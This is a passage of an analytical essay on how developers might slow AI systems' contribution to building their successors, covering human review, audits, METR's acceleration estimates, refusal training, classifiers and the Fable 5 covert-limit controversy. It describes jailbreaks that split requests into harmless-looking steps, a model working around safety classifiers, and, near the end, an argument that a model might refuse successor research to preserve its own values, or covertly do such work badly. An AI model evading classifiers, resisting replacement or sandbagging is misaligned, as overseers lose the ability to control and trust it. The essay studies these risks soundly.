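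Developers do not have to review everything equally, however. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review those that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. If reviewers become overloaded, the system should pause low-priority agents. In training, the important decisions include starting a large run, choosing which version of a model to build on, deploying a new model inside the company, and weakening the monitoring of agents. Changes to the evaluator are also important, because a faulty evaluator affects every later decision.

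Suppose only 5 of the 2,000 daily changes in the example are of this kind. The same reviewers could spend ten hours on each, while automated tests handle the other 1,995. People could still stop a successor, but they would lose most of the delay that comes from reviewing every change. Hundreds of small improvements a day could enter the code that trains the next model. Concentrated review therefore protects against one disastrous decision much better than it slows self-improvement.

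Somebody also has to decide which changes matter enough for people to review. If an AI system does the sorting, people never see the changes it wrongly marks as unimportant. If people do it, they use up the time they were trying to save. A partial solution is to sort changes by fixed facts, such as which files they touch or how much computing power a run needs, rather than by judging their content. This still misses harmful changes in ordinary-looking code and gradual harm from many small changes.

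Random checks help with the slow decline. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on it. When a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same confidence takes 90 audits. Such audits can reveal that staff have widely stopped understanding their own systems, but they would rarely catch a single planted flaw. Seventeen random audits among 2,000 changes would find it less than 1% of the time. No developer has yet tried this method.

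Developers could also test the reviewers by planting flaws and counting how many they catch, as airport security does by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read only about 50.

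Selective review can work only if the company decides in advance which decisions agents may never make. In a November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic said that it was considering human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which ones. A company can also abandon its own rule when waiting for approval slows its work too much, which is one argument for requiring approval by law.

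## How much AI research AI systems now do

A developer that reserves decisions for people loses some speed, and the loss depends on how much of the research its agents already do. The companies hold most of the evidence on that. In the second half of 2026, one of them let outsiders examine its evidence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

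The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

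Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

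METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. On the estimate that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. On the 1.4 estimate, AI would add only about 0.3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though developers also use compute for experiments.

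Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

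In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same document, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

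### Another explanation for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), gives a reason to doubt that AI assistance caused the change. The best scores on the Epoch index had already begun rising almost twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

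Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 jump, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same one-off gain from reasoning training a year later. This would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers' models, since other developers' earlier progress had already been fast.

METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that claim. The public scores could help settle the matter over time, because a one-off gain would leave progress on a steeper but straight line, while strong recursion should eventually make the line curve upwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains a hint of an upward curve. Adding Anthropic's latest internal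 models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, though this change is small compared with the width of METR's interval.

A straight line would not prove that AI is contributing little, though. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more every month just to keep progress steady.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer was then merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share in April for code that his company's models wrote or helped to write.

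Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, and Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it does imply. His simplest model is

U = M^β

where U is how many times more a researcher gets done, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time on code and AI didn't help with the rest, then U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

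The value of U is close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or poor substitute for other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will move the time they save on coding to other tasks, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total output to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough for the same rise.

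The quality of the code matters more.

| Assumption | Researcher's output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| A line of code is worth as much as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from a trial in early 2025, in which ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The figure may not apply to newer models. Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate, which other METR staff dispute, is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

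A 2.5-fold speed-up of researchers speeds up the company's research by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed grows as labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, research becomes about 1.65 times as fast when researchers become 2.5 times as fast, and researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

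### Working backwards from faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from METR's result and asks how much AI must be helping each researcher to account for that result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit a year, for a total of two. If progress has doubled to four units and compute still adds one, algorithms must now add three, which means they are improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power hasn't changed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra's range for the increase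 in labour is therefore four to nine times.

She then adds an allowance for the easy discoveries Anthropic has already made and arrives at roughly ten, so researchers would work as if they had ten days for every calendar day.

The calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If it starts from METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, it gives a labour speed-up of about 3.2 before any allowance for harder discoveries, which is not far from Kwa's 2.5. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether AI has made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive or ten times.

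Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, but self-reports are a poor measure of actual speed-up. Kwa mentions an earlier METR study in which developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, but that explanation applies less to people who use Claude all day. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

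### Writing code and raising a score

The totals do not show the large differences between kinds of work. In April 2026, Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement, and tests of separate skills show the same pattern.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos Preview clearly beats people at this task, but the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times faster.

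METR measures a broader range of tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. Anthropic reports that time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. That is more than seven doublings in two years. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, and has since added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models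 remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful if a program can check its answers, because a developer can run it four times and keep whichever attempt passes. At least one attempt will succeed about 94% of the time if the attempts fail independently, and less often if they tend to fail for the same reason. Without a reliable check, the developer has no easy way to tell which answers are right. A long time horizon is therefore much more useful in work that comes with a reliable automatic check.

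Agents have also improved at engineering jobs with no clear specification. Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, although another Claude model judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

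For the successor route, this is a substantial contribution. Training jobs that crash hold up the next model, and so does slow training code.

### Running a research project

Running an experiment means forming a hypothesis, designing a test, writing the code and deciding what to do next. Agents can now do all of this when a person has defined the problem and how to score the answer.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety question of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents, which shared their findings with each other, reached 97%.

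The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, at a cost of roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation for the successor route, where a method is useful only if it works on the next large model.

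Agents have also become better at reproducing published research. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives an agent a paper's code and data and tests whether it can reproduce the findings. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to roughly the maximum fifteen months later. Here too, the published results give the agent a fixed target.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment Salvaggio cites, in which agents stuck to approaches that had plainly failed. The difference may come from the feedback, since a number that isn't rising is easier to act on than the less clear signs that a study of an unanswered question is making no progress.

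### Choosing what to try

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next in a real investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had made a mistake, such as investigating the wrong cause of a crash. It gave several models the session up to that point and had each propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, then judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

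Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a further 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The first test is better evidence of improvement between models than of how they compare with people. Even as a comparison between models, it may be biased, because a Claude judge may favour the way Claude thinks.

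Deciding which research is worth doing seems to be harder. The next-step test covers only investigations already under way, in which a person had chosen the problem. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by training them on problems with checkable answers. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, which leaves very little to train on.

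Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce research taste. But it also suggests that models may acquire it in time, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

### The work that still needs people

People at Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggests this could change soon.

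Taking agents off the engineering and experiments would therefore slow a developer considerably but not stop it. If METR's main estimates are right, Anthropic would fall from 1.9 times its old pace to about 1.2 times. This would end the successor route as defined here, because AI would no longer contribute to the next model, but staff would keep building models much as they did in 2024.

A rule that applies to the human part of the work covers less of the work, but its proportional effect grows as agents get faster. Suppose a project used to take ten days, with eight for coding and experiments and two for human decisions. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days. A rule that doubles the time for decisions adds two days in either case, which lengthens the original project by 20% and the faster one by about 70%.

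Developers could avoid that delay if they can do without the judgement. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Testing more ideas can also make up for poor judgement. If an expert can narrow ten ideas to three without losing the good one, a developer without the expert can test all ten for a little over three times the cost.

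That cost may be trivial for a small experiment, but it is prohibitive for a training run that occupies much of a company's computing power for weeks. The April result also shows that a method can succeed on small models and fail on large ones. Human judgement is therefore hardest to replace in decisions about the most expensive experiments. A developer that reserves those decisions for people meaningfully slows the successor route, at least until agents get better at predicting which small results will hold up at full size.

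## Limits on a model's ability or willingness to do AI research

The restrictions discussed so far limit what an agent can access, such as tools, weights and training jobs. A developer can also limit the model itself, so that it does AI research badly or declines to do it. This could affect even the advice route, which needs no permissions, because the model would give people worse advice or none.

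Today's models are worse at choosing research problems than at writing code, though nobody intended this. A developer could deliberately limit a model's ability or willingness to do AI research by leaving the subject out of its training data, removing the knowledge after training, training the model to refuse AI research requests, weakening its answers to them, or passing them to a less capable model.

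### Leaving AI research out of the training data

A language model learns about machine learning from the papers, code and discussions in its training data. A developer can remove these before training, using keyword filters or *classifiers*, which are AI systems that sort text by subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, counts self-improving AI among the risks its members try to manage, but its examples of filtering come from biology, chemistry, weapons and hacking.

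AI research would be harder to filter out than weapons research, because so much of it is ordinary programming. Code that trains a neural network mostly loads files, multiplies matrices, spreads work across machines and records results. Claude fixed Anthropic's crashing training jobs by testing one setting at a time, as a programmer would with many other faults. Filtering out only papers and code about neural networks would leave such skills in place, while a filter broad enough to remove them would make the model a bad programmer.

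The model might also work out some of what the filter removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into an ability the developer tried to exclude. For example, the basic method of training a neural network, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error, follows from introductory calculus. Recent techniques for keeping a huge training run stable would be much harder to rediscover.

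But according to the Forum, filtering fails if a user puts the missing knowledge into the model's input or trains the model on it. Much AI research is public, so an agent with web access could look up a paper when it needed one. The agent would probably use an unfamiliar technique less skilfully than a model trained on thousands of examples of it, which would slow the work.

The developer also has to be willing to train its best model this way. If it uses the filtered model for its own research, that research suffers. If it trains a second, unfiltered model for its staff, the successor route continues as before and the filtering affects only customers.

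### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* removes knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. The developer can train the model further on examples that overwrite the unwanted knowledge, or alter how the network stores and retrieves it. The Frontier Model Forum classes unlearning as exploratory because a little further training on a small data set may restore the knowledge. The model may also infer the removed knowledge from related material it retains.

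Unlearning might last reasonably well in a model that customers use through its developer's website, because they usually cannot retrain it. It is a poor defence against the retraining route, which gives an agent the means to reverse the unlearning. An agent with a training service and a folder of machine-learning papers could try to relearn the subject by training on its own restatements of the papers, as the model in the SEAL experiments did with its passages. But SEAL tested only recall of facts, and skill at running experiments is probably harder to restore.

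Unlearning can in principle be more precise than filtering, since the developer can check after each step whether the model still programs well. But the skills overlap, so further training that makes a model bad at writing code for neural networks may well make it worse at scientific and statistical code too.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers already train models to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. They show the model examples of good refusals, or reward it for better answers, as judged by people or by another AI system that follows written principles. A developer could add examples in which the model declines to help build a more capable AI.

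This changes what the model does but leaves its abilities intact. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training can undo it quickly, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. Users can also get around it with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to defeat the training, for instance by rephrasing the request or splitting it into steps that look harmless.

AI research is easy to split into requests that look like ordinary programming. AlphaEvolve used a Gemini model to find a faster matrix routine that shortened Gemini's training, and the request could have looked almost the same as one to speed up a weather forecast. Training a model to refuse both requests would make it much less useful, but a model that accepted both would still contribute to its successor. To leave ordinary programming unaffected, refusal training has to target only requests that are plainly about building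 a large model, and a determined user can avoid making those.

Refusals may also weaken during recursive self-improvement, since training on a model's own outputs tends to erode them. A developer relying on refusals to prevent self-improvement would therefore have to retest them after each round of training.

### Weakening an answer or switching models

The last two methods act on each request as it arrives and leave the trained model unchanged. A classifier checks whether the request concerns a restricted subject. If it does, the service can weaken the model's answer or send the request to an older model, called a *fallback*.

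The service can weaken an answer by adding to or altering the text that the model reads. It can also use *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or switch on a small set of extra weights trained to make the model perform worse.

Some of these changes may have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes early prototypes that caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched caused no measurable increase in distress, but in interviews Mythos 5 still preferred a fallback over having its own abilities altered.

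An automated research loop would often filter out weakened answers that a user might not notice. If a program trains a small model with each suggested change and keeps only the changes that improve the score, it rejects weakened suggestions and the loop slows. Weakened answers would do more damage in work without a good test, where a poor suggestion could go into the next model unnoticed.

If requests fall back to an older model, the delay depends on how much worse that model is. The table shows scores that Anthropic published in June for Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8, which served as Fable 5's fallback. FrontierCode and SWE-bench Pro use tasks from real software projects.

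| Benchmark (%) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| FrontierCode (Diamond set) | 29.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scores less than half as much as Fable on FrontierCode, which would be a handicap in difficult engineering. But it beat GPT-5.5 on two of the three benchmarks and nearly matched it on the third. It also ranked second, behind Fable, on FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering problems that includes designing new training methods. Users whose requests went to Opus 4.8 in June therefore still got help from one of the best models available.

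The Terminal-Bench result also shows that classifiers can interfere with ordinary programming. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%. Most of these interruptions probably came from the cybersecurity classifier, since the limit on AI development did not yet use a fallback when Anthropic launched Fable. But AI development overlaps with ordinary programming at least as much as cybersecurity does.

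Both methods run on the developer's servers, so a customer cannot remove them. A clever prompt may still get past the classifier, though Anthropic considers its cybersecurity classifiers extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. An agent may also try to get past a classifier to finish its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in rare cases during internal use. Together with a few cases of launching other agents without permission checks, these made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

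### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried both methods within three days. On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics. It described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a query fell back to Opus 4.8.

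Page 13 of the system card described a different kind of limit. In the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". The examples were building systems for *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure to spread training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable would still answer, but the user would not know that Anthropic had weakened the answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

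AI researchers began protesting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the secret withdrawal of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Late on Wednesday, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

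*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

When refusals are visible, a user can probe the classifier by seeing which versions of a prompt it flags and adjusting the wording until one gets through. To resist this, the developer has to block requests that merely resemble the forbidden ones, which also blocks more innocent users' requests.

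Broadening a classifier can quickly add false alarms. In a made-up example, 200 requests in every million concern frontier development. A narrow classifier catches 180 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100. In total, it flags about 0.03% of traffic. A broader classifier catches 198 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, so catching 18 more frontier-development requests adds about 900 false alarms. Anthropic warned users to expect more false alarms after the switch but did not publish figures.

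Harmless questions were already triggering other safeguards on the same model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch caused a downgrade to Opus 4.8.

The revised system card describes the visible version. In Anthropic's apps, the older model answers and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have asked for an automatic fallback.

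### Later models and other developers

The limit remained in place after the protests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, still lists help with developing competing AI models as a separate ground for refusal, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. Anthropic charges for these refusals to discourage people from trying to get around its safeguards at scale. As of September 2026, it reported a low volume of false positives in this category, but if few requests concern model development, those false positives could still be a large share of what the classifier flags.

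The guide covers Fable 5.1 and several newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but does not specify which grounds for refusal apply to each model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in Fable 5.2, which was released in November. It is unclear whether the limit on AI development also applies to that model.

The fallback model has also improved for some biology requests, which now go from Fable to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. If Anthropic updates the fallback for AI development in the same way, blocked users will keep getting better help, though they will lag behind the best model.

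Anthropic told Fortune that terms forbidding customers to build competing models are standard across the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). No other leading developer seems to have announced a classifier that enforces such terms by limiting help with AI research. Terms alone mainly restrict customers who already intended to comply, because others can break them and hope nobody notices.

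### Anthropic's reasons and its own research

Anthropic's main argument for a technical limit is that a ban in the terms of service slows honest companies and gives an advantage to those most willing to ignore it. Anthropic also worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it is unsure how severe the risk is. It is particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, and it repeated this concern in October when discussing distillation.

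The argument is sound on enforcement, since a classifier applies to honest and dishonest customers alike. How much the limit slows a rival depends on what else the rival can use. OpenAI has its own strong models and uses them heavily, so losing access to Fable would barely affect the successor route there. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

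A company without a strong model of its own would lose more, but it could still use Opus 4.8, another developer's model or published weights. The limit would slow the successor route roughly to the extent that Fable is more useful than the best substitute. The 0.03% figure is a poor guide to the size of that effect. Very few organisations train frontier models, so a limit on a tiny share of traffic could matter a great deal to them or hardly at all.

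The limit does not apply to Anthropic's own research, since the guide describes the restricted category as work on *competing* models. The June system card describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, including an investigation into steering a model and the improvement of an evaluation pipeline. In its November investor presentation, Anthropic described using Mythos to get Claude running on AMD chips, which the company had not used before. Willison records that this took three days with almost no human help, whereas moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months.

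That work is close to the infrastructure and chip engineering that Anthropic will not let Fable do for competitors, and it shows that the withheld help can be valuable. But the limit does not restrict recursive self-improvement at Anthropic itself, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest. Anthropic expects Claude eventually to find ways of getting more out of its computing power entirely by itself, and the Fable safeguards would not slow that.

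Anthropic also gave a competitive reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and the company does not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for instance by optimising their chips. A limit could help preserve this lead even if AI progress continued at the same speed.

### The critics' case

Critics objected to both the limit and its secrecy, and Anthropic's change dealt only with the secrecy. While the limit was hidden, a researcher who got a bad answer could not tell whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. This would have spoiled comparisons between models and made every result in the restricted area suspect. Users also cannot report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had less information to correct its classifier.

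In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for biology. After Anthropic did so, he credited it for changing quickly but said the change had not fully restored trust.

The complaint about competition still applies after the change. Lambert saw the limit as a way for Anthropic to entrench its lead. Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify acting as monopolists. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the motive is safety or competitive advantage, because the same limit serves both. A company mainly worried about the pace of AI development would have reason to restrict its own research too, while a company mainly worried about careless rivals would not.

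Academic researchers may bear much of the burden. They often have no strong model of their own, and their studies of how models train are easy to mistake for attempts to build a competitor. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would suffer whenever it involved developing AI. According to Goldman, he also argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress in general.

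The revised safeguards are supposed to affect only frontier model development and leave most AI research alone, so the harm depends on how well the classifier tells the two apart, which it cannot do perfectly. A university group testing a new training method on a small model may write much the same code as a company that plans to use it on a large one. Slowing the university group does little to slow the successor route, because the group cannot afford to train a frontier model. Slowing such groups may also delay safety research, much of which involves training models and studying the results. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

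### Jeremy Howard's reversal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, proposed reversing the limit, so that the developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that the leader would not gain even more power over the rest. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, but Willison quotes him as saying that a company that does want to slow it should start by restricting its own use of its best model.

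His rule addresses the gap in Anthropic's by restricting the successor route inside the leading company, which has the strongest model, a great deal of computing power and the experienced staff.

It would not stop the frontier from advancing, though. The leader's staff could keep working without AI, or with the company's second-best model. On METR's main estimates, Anthropic without AI would still progress at about 1.2 times its old pace, compared with 1.9 times now. Other developers could use the top model to catch up and then move ahead.

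Suppose a second developer is half a year behind the leader, measured in progress at the old pace. It uses the leader's model and advances at 1.9 times the old pace, while the leader advances at 1.2 times. The gap closes by 0.7 years of progress per year, so the second developer catches up in about eight and a half months. The two then take turns in the lead, and whichever is ahead has to slow down. If each leads half the time, the frontier advances at about 1.55 times the old pace. With five developers level, the frontier advances at about 1.76 times that pace, because the rule restricts only one of them at a time.

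These figures assume that every developer would benefit from the model as much as Anthropic does, which overstates the benefit to those with less computing power. They still show that Howard's rule slows the frontier most when one company is far ahead, and less as others catch up. Part of the self-improvement moves from the leader to its competitors. Total progress across the industry could rise, since developers that now rely on weaker models would get a better one.

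The rule also depends on knowing which model is best, so a leading company could avoid it by keeping its strongest model unreleased and unranked. If the top model is dangerous in the hands of developers with poor safeguards, as Anthropic fears, giving all developers access increases that danger. A company could adopt half of Howard's proposal, barring itself without opening access to others, but it would give up its lead with no assurance that anyone else would slow down.

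### Models that decline on their own

Another proposal is for models themselves to decline to do *capabilities research* (research that makes AI systems more capable), no matter who asks. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this would apply to a developer's own staff.

One argument that a model might refuse to do AI research appeals to the model's own interests, if it has any. A model that works on its successor is helping to build a replacement rather than improving itself, and its developer will retire it once the replacement is ready. The replacement may have different values, so a model that cares what happens after it is gone would have a reason to refuse, much as people have reason to be cautious about building machines that might not share their values.

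This reason may no longer apply once an AI can do research as well as the best people, which is when it is most needed. Such an AI might find ways to become more capable while keeping its values largely intact, for example by choosing new training data for itself. Unlike a human researcher, it could run and test copies of itself. It could also start from the training method that produced it, which would probably be among the best available and might well produce similar systems. It could improve more slowly than an AI that did not care about its values, but a lead of a few months might be enough to stay ahead.

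A developer could instead train the model to refuse for other reasons, such as a general principle that AI systems should not speed up their own development. The refusal would then not depend on the model's interests, but the developer could still remove it with a modest amount of further training, or keep a version for its researchers that was never trained to refuse. The refusal is therefore a small obstacle for a developer that wants to continue the research. It might help a developer that has decided to stop, because staff who wanted to restart the work would have to retrain the model first, which colleagues could notice.

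With today's models, general refusal would probably slow a developer but not stop it, because staff could do the work themselves or use another company's model. It would also hinder safety research. A model that declined to help train more capable systems might have refused Anthropic's April project on weak models supervising stronger ones.

How the model declines also matters. An open refusal lets the developer know what work remains undone, but if the model does the work badly while appearing to help, the developer can no longer trust its code, experiments or safety tests. Researchers raised this objection to the hidden version of Fable's limit, and it would be more serious inside a company whose agents help test the next model.

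A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The model could do ordinary engineering and safety research but refuse to start a very large training run, or to change the tests the developer uses to choose which model to keep, without a person's approval. This would provide a second check if someone misconfigured the model's permissions, but it would not slow most of the work of building a successor model.

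## Limits on research compute

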